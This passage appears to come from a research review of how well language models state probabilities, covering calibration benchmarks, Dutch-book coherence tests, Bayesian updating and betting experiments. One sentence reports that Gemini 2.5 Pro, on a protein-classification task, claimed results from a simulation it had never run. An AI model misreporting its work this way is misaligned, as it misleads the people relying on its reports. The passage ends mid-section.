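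Forecasting questions are a good test because a model can't have memorized the outcomes. Nel's benchmark, KalshiBench, takes its questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on future events. Nel gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions that resolved after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among them. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 0.120. The other four ranged from 0.284 to 0.395, and GPT-5.2 had the highest. Nel concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

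There is probably a mistake behind the worst of these numbers. Nel's prompt asked for an answer of "yes" or "no" and then for the model's confidence that the answer is "yes". A model that answers "no" should therefore usually write a number below 50. The counts in Nel's tables suggest that most of the models often didn't. (The average confidence below treats a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no".)

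| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 204 | 42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 231 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 228 | 117 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once. It was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer, so the scoring treated a confident, correct "no" as a confident, wrong "yes". Other figures in the paper fit this explanation. Nel reports that 27.7% of GPT-5.2's answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong, but also gives its accuracy in roughly that range as 33.7%. Both figures can be correct only if 33.7% is the share of events that happened, not the share of answers that were right.

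The models were still overconfident, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by about 5 points for Claude, 15 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in these averages, so the true calibration errors would be somewhat larger, but GPT-5.2 is no longer an outlier. The evidence that reasoning hurts calibration comes mainly from GPT-5.2, and other work suggests otherwise. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 0.12 on a set of proof tasks, which tied for the best of the models tested. When it gave its highest level of confidence, the error was 0.008.

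Claude seems to have followed the prompt, so its figures are more trustworthy, but they aren't especially impressive. Its Brier score on Nel's questions was 0.227, while always answering 40%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.240. Nel puts the best human forecasters at 0.15 to 0.20.

The best models seem to do better on questions that already have answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 of these and kept them private. Some are calculations or puzzles about physical objects, some ask for a particular word in a famous book, and some are practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had a minute and an internet connection for each question (0.105). Guessing at random and giving each guess a probability of 25%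 would score 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse.

A Brier score depends on how often the model is right as well as how well it judges its own reliability, so a low score doesn't prove good calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had said 82.7% every time, it would have scored about 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so it must have been more confident, on average, when it was right. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to say 25% even though they guessed right more often than that.

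Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst of the fifteen, at 0.367. Joshi found the same model capturing the wrong chess pieces with great confidence, so its trouble there probably wasn't specific to chess. More reasoning didn't seem to hurt in this test either. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident when their stated confidence is very high. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its average confidence in them was 98.5%, which implies about two errors, but only 82.9% were right, which means 21 errors. Results vary this much between models and tasks, so good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence of good calibration on forecasts.

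### Token probabilities or stated ones

Wagner and Abend argue that token probabilities should not be used as probabilities of events. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model trained to imitate text will give "heads" a probability that reflects how often people write it. If the model is instead trained to predict correctly, it should put all its probability on "heads", because always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads 60% of the time and tails otherwise is right 52% of the time. The best answer is 0.6 only if the prompt asks for the probability.

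On this view, it is a category error to call token probabilities overconfident, because a model trained to give the best answer should assign that answer a higher probability than its chance of being right. *Express Your Doubts* goes further in its abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and says that putting the probability in the output is the only theoretically sound method. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they think better models and training can fix this.

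Chen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared GPT-4's judgments of 10,000 news items with how the companies' shares moved that day. GPT-4 was right about 72.5% of the time in the tenth of items where its token probabilities were furthest from 50–50, and less than half the time in the lower tenths. Stated confidence was less stable, and with GPT-3.5 it often did no better than chance. Chen and colleagues describe the token probabilities as the model's inner beliefs and compare stated confidence to a survey answer.

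These positions conflict less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues showed that higher token probabilities go with more right answers, which can be true even if all the probabilities are much too high. Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions correctly. The probabilities of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Yet both were badly calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.36 and 0.37. The token probabilities could therefore help someone decide which answers to double-check, but they were too poorly calibrated to use as credences.

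A researcher who knows the correct answers to enough questions can correct miscalibrated token probabilities. If answers with a token probability of 0.99 turn out right 72% of the time, the researcher can treat 0.99 as 0.72. This works only if new questions resemble the old ones.

The finance results also come from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of factual questions. Stated confidence had the highest AUROC for both models on all three sets. With GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, it reached 0.86, compared with 0.76 for sampling frequency and 0.69 for asking whether the answer was true. However, the other two methods used only five samples per question, so their confidence estimates were coarse. For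 current chat models, the stated number seems the better default, mostly because the alternatives are expensive or unavailable.

### Asking for a lower and an upper probability

A model can state 50% with very different amounts of information. It should give 50% to a fair coin landing heads, where it has all the relevant information, and it might also give 50% to an obscure company having made a profit last year, where it has almost none.

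Yang and colleagues let models express this difference by asking for two numbers, the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one. Both should be 50% for the coin, but they might be 10% and 90% for the company. The width of the interval measures the model's uncertainty about the probability itself.

The two numbers can be read as prices. De Finetti made people name a single price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket. Without that requirement, the lower probability is the most someone would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would accept to sell one. Someone who gives 10% and 90% would buy for up to 10 cents, sell for 90 cents or more, and otherwise do nothing. This reading also explains the rule in Yang and colleagues' prompt that the lower probabilities of competing answers can't add up to more than 1.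 Someone who broke it would pay more than $1 for a full set of tickets of which only one could win.

A probability interval could also explain why Smolin and Wilder's hypothetical model stated 60% but refused a bet that breaks even at 33%. If the interval ran from 25% to 90%, a cautious model could reasonably refuse, because the bet loses on average at the bottom of that range. Yang and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of caution. On ambiguous factual questions, a model's answer agreed most often with the rule of picking the answer with the highest lower probability.

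But a model that always gives the interval "between 0 and 100%" is never wrong, and could justify refusing any bet it might lose. Interval widths are informative only if they shrink when the model gets more evidence.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which GPT-5 mini had to work out a rule for rewriting words from a set of examples. They also changed some letters in the examples to lower case at random. More examples help the model work out the rule, but it can't predict which letters will be changed at random, however many examples it sees. When they gave the model more examples, it made fewer mistakes and its intervals narrowed, but its uncertainty on an ordinary confidence question stayed high. When they kept the number of examples at 80 and increased the randomness, its uncertainty on the ordinary question rose, while its intervals stayed about the same width.

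The intervals separated missing evidence from chance, at least in an artificial task. On ordinary questions, using the intervals instead of a single number raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC by four or five points on each set, but made almost no difference for GPT-5. The case for asking for an interval is strongest when a model has little evidence, because a single number can't show that.

### Training a model to state better probabilities

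Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, because even a wild guess is sometimes right and there is no penalty when it is wrong.

Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from that reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model claims 80% confidence. If it is right, it earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If it is wrong, it earns 0 − 0.8² = −0.64. At 50% confidence, the rewards would be 0.75 and −0.25, so a wrong answer costs much less if the model admits its doubts.

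With the Brier penalty alone, the model could learn to give obviously wrong answers with 0% confidence, since these are perfectly calibrated. The full reward removes this incentive. An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right earns p² on average, so an answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36, while a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. If the penalty were logarithmic instead, the 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average, and the model would do better to be wrong on purpose.

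The same reward can be written as a collection of bets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) considers a system that answers only when its confidence is at least a threshold t, and then scores 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong. Adding up these scores over every threshold from 0 to 1 and doubling the total gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward, so training on that reward in effect trains the model for every threshold at once.

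Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Before training, they removed some of the paragraphs the model needed. They also varied whether the model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
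| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right answers only, with analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Brier reward, without analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Brier reward, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, and accuracy hardly changed. Asking for an analysis without changing the reward helped only a little, so most of the gain came from the reward. On other datasets the error was 0.21, which is roughly half the error after ordinary training but still large. In a separate experiment with math problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

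Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later found a limit to this method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before any such training, fewer than 5% of replies from the three small models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5. The training can only reward numbers that the model writes, so a model that almost never writes 30% has little chance to learn that 30% would have scored well.

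When they trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model had mostly shifted between a few high numbers until its average confidence was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues' model did better. Its AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.54 before training to 0.69 after, so the problem may depend on the model or the task.

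Wang, Luo and colleagues address this by first teaching the model to use the whole scale. They sample 50 answers to each training question and give each answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. They then choose training examples so that every target appears equally often, before applying a reward for calibration. This improved both calibration and AUROC with all five reward methods they tried. *RL-ARC* (2026) takes a different approach and also trains on the confidence the model states about its reasoning. Both Damani and colleagues and Wang, Luo and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, so the gains could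 be quite different in the largest models.

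## Tests of whether a model's stated probabilities agree with each other

To test coherence, researchers ask a model for the probabilities of several related events and check whether one probability distribution could have produced all the numbers. Unlike calibration tests and training with a Brier reward, coherence tests don't need questions with known answers.

The usual check relies on a theorem by de Finetti. Stated probabilities for a finite number of events are coherent if and only if they allow no Dutch book, meaning that nobody can guarantee a profit by buying and selling bets on those events with the stated probabilities as prices.

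In these tests, the model answers ordinary questions and never places a bet. The researcher treats its stated probabilities as prices and computes the profit a bookmaker could have guaranteed by betting against it at those prices. The profit only measures how badly the probabilities disagree, so it doesn't matter whether the model dislikes risk or cares about money.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If all the numbers come from a single probability distribution, every ticket is priced fairly under that distribution, and any combination of bets makes zero profit on average. A combination that won in every outcome would make a positive profit on average, so no such combination exists. The other half, that incoherent numbers always allow a guaranteed profit, follows from the method for calculating that profit.

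### Calculating the guaranteed profit

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar set out this method in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Let pᵢ be the model's stated probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who buys bᵢ tickets on event i pays bᵢpᵢ and receives bᵢMᵢⱼ. A negative bᵢ means selling tickets. The guaranteed profit is

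max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bookmaker picks the bets that maximize its worst-case profit. The total stake must be limited because otherwise the bookmaker could double the profit by doubling every bet.

In the earlier example from this study, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges and 0.8167 to the combined range. Trading one ticket on each of the three ranges guaranteed a profit of about three cents. If the total stake is limited to one, the best strategy is to make the same trade with a third of a ticket on each range, which guarantees 0.0111, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

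The same number measures how far the model's answers are from being coherent. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which add up correctly apart from rounding. The three changes must together close a gap of 0.0334, so they can't all be smaller than this. In general, the guaranteed profit equals the smallest amount d for which the model's answers can be made coherent by changing each probability by at most d.

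This can be shown with a game in which an opponent picks a coherent forecast and the bookmaker then places bets to maximize expected profit under that forecast. The bookmaker does best by putting the whole stake on the event where the model's number is furthest from the forecast, and the expected profit is that difference. The opponent therefore picks the forecast that makes the largest difference as small as possible. By the minimax theorem from game theory, the bookmaker can guarantee the same profit even when betting first. This also proves the second half of de Finetti's theorem, because incoherent numbers differ from every coherent forecast on at least one event, so the bookmaker has a guaranteed profit.

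### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to forecasts of share prices. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, but not the company's name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with borders at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model had to give a probability for each event to four decimal places, in a separate session for each event and without access to its other answers.

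All fifteen models gave incoherent forecasts on average. The mean guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B (an open-weight model from OpenAI), to 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Even 0.002 is about forty times what rounding could produce. Mistral's 0.199 means that, on an average stock-day, any coherent forecast would have to differ from its answers by about 20 percentage points on at least one event.

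The models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. One reason is that next-day returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only the curve would score about 0.205 on these 14 events, so a better model had little room to outperform the others.

More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this connection is mathematical, because replacing incoherent probabilities with the closest coherent ones, measured by squared distance, reduces the total squared error whichever outcome occurs. For the three ranges above, the reduction is 3 × 0.0111², or about 0.0004. For Mistral, it would be at least 0.04 across the 14 events, or about 0.003 per event. Incoherence therefore accounts for some of the models' inaccuracy, but this minimum reduction is too small to explain most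 of the 0.019 difference between the best and worst Brier scores.

### The same events, asked about differently

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions but kept the same 14 events. They ran these experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, chosen partly because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent, so other models may respond differently.

Asking about all 14 events in one query reduced the incoherence to about the size of the rounding error. Pairing each event with its opposite also helped, but pairing events with a looser logical connection made the answers less coherent than asking about them one at a time.

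Averaging repeated answers helped only a little. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number in all five runs 95% of the time, so there was little random variation to remove, and the inconsistencies between its answers were stable across runs.

The researchers added irrelevant remarks from the person requesting the forecast, and some increased the guaranteed profit roughly tenfold. In one of the worst, the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Expressing optimism about the stock had a similar effect. Mentioning a phone battery at 70%, or a cup of coffee that morning, also made the forecasts significantly less coherent.

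It makes sense that a suggested number would make a model's probabilities disagree. If the note changed the model's view of the stock, a higher probability for "the price will rise" should come with a lower one for "the price will not rise". But if the note pulls both answers towards 70%, their total moves towards 140%.

Relevant information didn't reliably make the forecasts more coherent either. Including in the prompt a count of how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range helped, but telling the model to make the count itself and then adjust it using judgment made the forecasts less coherent. So did adding the company's name and a recent headline.

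Stated probabilities are less consistent when questions connect events. When the researchers asked about two stocks, adding events such as "stock A falls in this range and stock B in that one" raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024. Some of that rise could come from having more events, since adding events can never lower the measure. But in a separate comparison with the number of events fixed, the more closely connected sets still had higher incoherence.

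### Arithmetic within a conversation

The near-perfect result for 14 events in one query may be due to simple arithmetic. A model that has just written 30% for an event can subtract 30 from 100 to get the probability of the opposite event. The two will add up to 100% even if the 30% was a guess.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, more directly compared asking forecasting questions in separate conversations with asking them in a single one. The questions covered politics, technology and other public matters. The paper tested whether the stated probabilities followed three rules. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability, the probabilities of a full set of competing outcomes must add up to one, and an event can't be less likely than a narrower event it includes. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than one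 of at least 90%.

When each question had its own conversation, the models broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent common representation that would keep their answers consistent between conversations.

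On this evidence, coherence within one conversation mostly shows that a model can do arithmetic with numbers it can see. Coherence between separate conversations is better evidence that the answers have a common source, but that source could still be a simple calculation. In the stock task, a model that always counted the past returns in each range and reported the proportions would be perfectly coherent in every session, but its answers would show little about what it would say when it had nothing to count.

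Incoherent stated probabilities are also weak evidence that a model lacks a usable belief. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a model's written probability can roughly indicate the belief that guides its actions without matching it exactly. Yamin and colleagues note that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that aren't fully coherent, as people often do. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probabilities estimated from a model's internal activations rarely obeyed the laws of probability exactly, but generally needed only modest adjustments to do so.

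### Ten checks for forecasters

If coherent models are usually more accurate, a coherence test might identify good forecasters before the outcomes are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten logical rules. They took forecasting questions from prediction platforms and news articles, used a language model to build sets of related questions, and asked forecasting models each question separately. They also measured inconsistency by a bookmaker's guaranteed profit, but their version penalizes errors near 0 and 100% more heavily. A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

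The table shows the results for the news questions. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The correlations compare inconsistency with Brier scores across all the forecasters, so a positive number means less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. The last column is calculated from the rules and shows whether a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would pass.

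| Rule for events A, B and C | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score | Always 50% passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 52% | −0.36 | Yes |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 53% | 0.13 | Yes |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 18% | 0.21 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 57% | 0.02 | Yes |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 23% | 0.54 | Yes |
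| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | −0.24 | Yes |
| P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 45% | −0.11 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 63% | 0.63 | No |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 66% | 0.71 | No |
| P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 54% | 0.75 | No |

The three rules that a model would break by always answering 50% had the three highest correlations with accuracy. This makes sense, because a model that knows nothing can pass many of the other rules by answering near 50%, but to pass the multiplication rule it has to give lower probabilities to more demanding combinations of events. The pattern is less clear on the questions from prediction platforms. The multiplication rule for two events still had the highest correlation there, at 0.92, but the rule for "A or B"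 had a correlation of only 0.20.

These correlations come from a small group of models, all from 2024 or earlier, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. General ability didn't seem to explain everything, though, because the models' error rates on a set of college exam questions correlated less strongly with their Brier scores (0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets of forecasting questions) than the best consistency checks did.

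They also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Before giving a final answer, the system asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the probabilities until they satisfied a chosen rule. For instance, if the model gave an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the system would settle on about 45% and 55%. The forecasts became more consistent on the chosen rule, but they didn't reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. Any gain in accuracy may have been too small to detect. Moving those two probabilities by five points each lowers the average squared error by only 0.0025, which is easy to miss when the forecasts are off by much more.

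### Updating on evidence

The laws of probability also say how much a forecast should change when new evidence arrives. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 30% chance of having diabetes, and then sees a blood test result that 60% of diabetic patients and 20% of other patients would have. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.18/0.32, or about 56%.

The 30% is the prior, the 60% and 20% are the likelihoods, and the 56% is the posterior. A researcher can ask a model for all four numbers and check whether its posterior matches the one calculated from the other three.

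In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used real diabetes records to test whether seven models update their probabilities consistently with Bayes' rule. They got each model's probability that a patient had diabetes after showing it some of the patient's measurements (the prior), and again after showing it the rest (the posterior). They also got the model's probabilities for the remaining measurements if the patient did or did not have diabetes, and used these with the prior to calculate the posterior that Bayes' rule implies. The mean squared difference between the two posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. This corresponds to a typical mismatch of about 24 percentage points for Llama and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least consistent. For every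 model except GPT-4o, the posterior the model gave predicted the diagnosis less accurately than its prior.

These results probably exaggerate the problem. The models often refused to state a probability of diabetes, so the researchers told them to answer "T" or "F" and used the token probabilities, which can be close to 0 or 100% even when a model is unsure. The study's figures suggest that this happened. Its abstract gives the average mismatch as at most 30 points, which is consistent with a typical mismatch of 50 points only if the two posteriors were usually either nearly equal or nearly 100 points apart, as one would expect from a model that switches between confident "T" and "F" answers.

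Asher and Bhar (2024) point out in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* that the token probabilities of a sentence and its negation usually add up to less than one, because the two share the total with every other text the model could produce next. Normalizing makes these two add up to one, but logically equivalent sentences can still get different probabilities. A model that writes its probabilities as numbers doesn't have to divide them among all possible texts, so it can write 30% for a sentence and 70% for its negation.

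Other studies found more orderly updating. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared how far models' probabilities moved with how far they should have moved, getting the priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate conversations. It found that larger models were more consistent. The measure is a correlation, however, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still get a perfect score. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same measure in games with several rounds and found that updates became less consistent with Bayes' theorem as the games went on.

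In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models saw sequences of flips from a biased coin. They updated their probabilities broadly in line with Bayes' theorem, and most of their errors came from bad starting probabilities. A model can therefore update correctly and still give poor forecasts.

Updating exactly by Bayes' theorem can make forecasts worse. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models departed from the theorem under several ways of taking in evidence. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, and the rules of thumb often did better on the task. Chen, Jörke and colleagues take this to mean that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. Suppose a model treats each of three independent symptoms as ten times as common with a disease as without it, when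 each is only twice as common. Exact updating multiplies the odds of disease by 1,000, but the right factor is 8. A model that updated more cautiously would violate Bayes' theorem but give odds closer to the correct ones.

In the diabetes study, by contrast, the calculated posterior predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own posterior for six of the seven models. So forcing a model's answers to obey Bayes' theorem can improve them or make them worse, depending on how good the likelihoods are.

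Much of the failure to update correctly seems to disappear when models can do the calculations. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave models the prior probabilities and the exact probability of every experimental result. Without reasoning, the models gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than a program that used Bayes' theorem and chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, Gemma-4-31B matched the program. In a harder version with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro determined that it needed a simulation, then reported results from one it had never run. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the program too.

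But the prompt contained every number needed for the protein task, so success shows that a model can solve a probability problem. A game of Twenty Questions, in which the model had to identify an animal, came closer to testing the model's own beliefs. The researchers compared its probabilities for the animals with those implied by its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

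### Questions without answers

Researchers can use coherence tests on events far in the future because the tests don't require outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The mean guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by 2028, so that others could compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known.

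Even then, a bad result is informative because of the equivalence between profit and distance. The correct probabilities, whatever they are, must be coherent, so if a model's answers have a guaranteed profit of 0.20, at least one of them is wrong by at least 20 percentage points. We can know this before the event happens. A guaranteed profit of zero does not show that the answers are accurate, since coherent probabilities can still be completely wrong. The same reasoning applies to questions that no event will ever settle, including moral ones.

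## Experiments in which models place bets

In *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, Tang and Kejriwal (2022) gave multiple-choice bets to BERT and three related models, all from before ChatGPT. The task was to choose the outcome with the highest expected gain, with prizes such as a diamond or a plastic pen. The models could do this only after extra training on bets with the same structure. When the structure changed, their performance fell by more than 25% on average, though it stayed well above chance. Current chat models can usually follow the rules of a bet without special training, so researchers have recently studied what these models' bets reveal about their credences.

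### Larger stakes and better predictions

Michael Todasco's pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tests whether models bet more when they are more likely to be right. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then predicted which answers would be correct. They saw each question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name.

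In the control runs, the predictors only answered yes or no. In the betting runs, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, on each prediction. They started with a million coins and bet at even odds. Every run had four rounds of 25 questions, and the predictors learned how they had done in each round before starting the next.

The predictions were right 79.1% of the time without stakes and 81.5% with them. Each condition had 5,400 predictions but only nine runs, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Even a clear gain wouldn't have shown that the stakes caused it, because the control prompt addressed the model as a careful forecaster and the betting prompt addressed it as an expert gambler.

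Accuracy rose significantly faster in the betting runs, from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last, than in the control runs, where it rose from 79.4% to 82.3%. Nearly half of the extra improvement comes from the betting runs' lower starting accuracy.

The more interesting result is how closely accuracy followed the size of the stake:

| Stake in LLMCoin | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
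| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost. But larger bets did better partly for reasons unrelated to confidence. The predictors started with a million coins and had to spread them over 150 bets in each round, which allowed an average stake of about 6,700. By the last round they had 4.3 million on average, enough for an average stake of more than 28,000. Their accuracy also improved over time, so large bets would have done better than small ones even if the predictors had sized their bets at random within each round. That could explain much of the gap between the small stakes and the 10,001–40,000 group. It can't explain the success of the largest bets, because no betting run got more than 89.3% right in any round.

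The predictors may also have been judging the answering models more than the questions. Four of the six answering models got at least 90% of the questions right, while the other two got 22% and 38%. Someone who always bet on the strong four and against the weak two would have been right 86.2% of the time without reading the questions. In the betting runs, the predictors bet on each of the strong four at least 97% of the time. Knowing that a model is good at arithmetic is a fair reason for a high credence, so the stakes still carried information, but perhaps little about individual questions.

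Todasco never asked for a probability, so his study can't show whether the stakes matched the probabilities the model would have stated, or whether asking for a number would have worked as well. The stakes would also be hard to convert into probabilities. To win as many coins as possible on average, a predictor should have bet about 100,000 on each of the ten predictions it was most confident in in the first round, and almost nothing on the other 140. Stakes chosen that way show which predictions the model ranks highest, but not whether it gives them a probability of 80% or 99%.

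### Betting against a crowd's forecast

Pal and colleagues compared models' bets with their stated beliefs. The December 2025 version of their study used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts. Each question had at least 100 forecasters and opened after the training cutoffs of all seven models they tested. They asked each model how likely the event was, collecting both written numbers and token probabilities. They then gave the model an imaginary $100, presented the crowd's forecast as a market price, and required it to bet. Some prompts told the model to maximize its expected money (linear utility), and others told it to maximize the expected logarithm of its money (the Kelly criterion).

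One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The crowd put the probability at 45.4%. If a model's stated probability is 30%, a "No" ticket that costs 54.6 cents has an expected value of 70 cents by the model's estimate, and the optimal bet under the Kelly criterion is $34 on "No". Pal and colleagues measured how far each bet was from the optimal one. A $10 bet on "No" would be $24 away, and a $10 bet on "Yes" would be $44 away.

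Under logarithmic utility, most models were further from their own optimal bets, on average, than both a bettor who never staked anything and one who assumed that every event had a 50% chance.

The distances under linear utility are harder to interpret because the optimal bet is always the full $100. On the revenue question, the optimal bet is $100 on "Yes" at a stated probability of 46% and $100 on "No" at 45%, so a change of one percentage point moves the optimal bet by $200.

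Pal and colleagues also ignored the amount bet and checked whether the model bet on the side that its stated probability made attractive. No model did this more than 79% of the time under any combination of utility function and belief measure, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. The models' choices under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90, so they were choosing sides consistently rather than at random, but not in the way their stated probabilities implied.

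Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this for the strongest models. On the fair-coin bets, where a logarithmic bettor should stake $33, GPT-4o and both Gemini models were exactly right. GPT-4o mini and Mistral were between $8 and $21 off, and Llama was $33 off, no closer than if it had bet nothing. The strong models were right even though the sample prompt wrongly gave $13.30 as the stake on "No" for a bettor with a credence of 15% facing a price of 25%. The Kelly stake is $40.

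But a fair coin can't show whether a model tends to bet on the outcome it thinks more likely, regardless of the price. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance and sees a price of 25% should bet on it, even though it probably won't happen. Because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely, a model that tends to ignore the price in this way could pass the coin test and still bet the wrong way on Metaculus questions. A coin that lands heads 40% of the time would have been a better test.

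### The price appears only in the betting prompt

The models also had different information when they bet than when they stated their beliefs. In the prompts that Pal and colleagues print, the belief question does not mention the crowd's forecast, but the betting prompt does, and then includes an instruction to form an independent estimate and compare it with the price.

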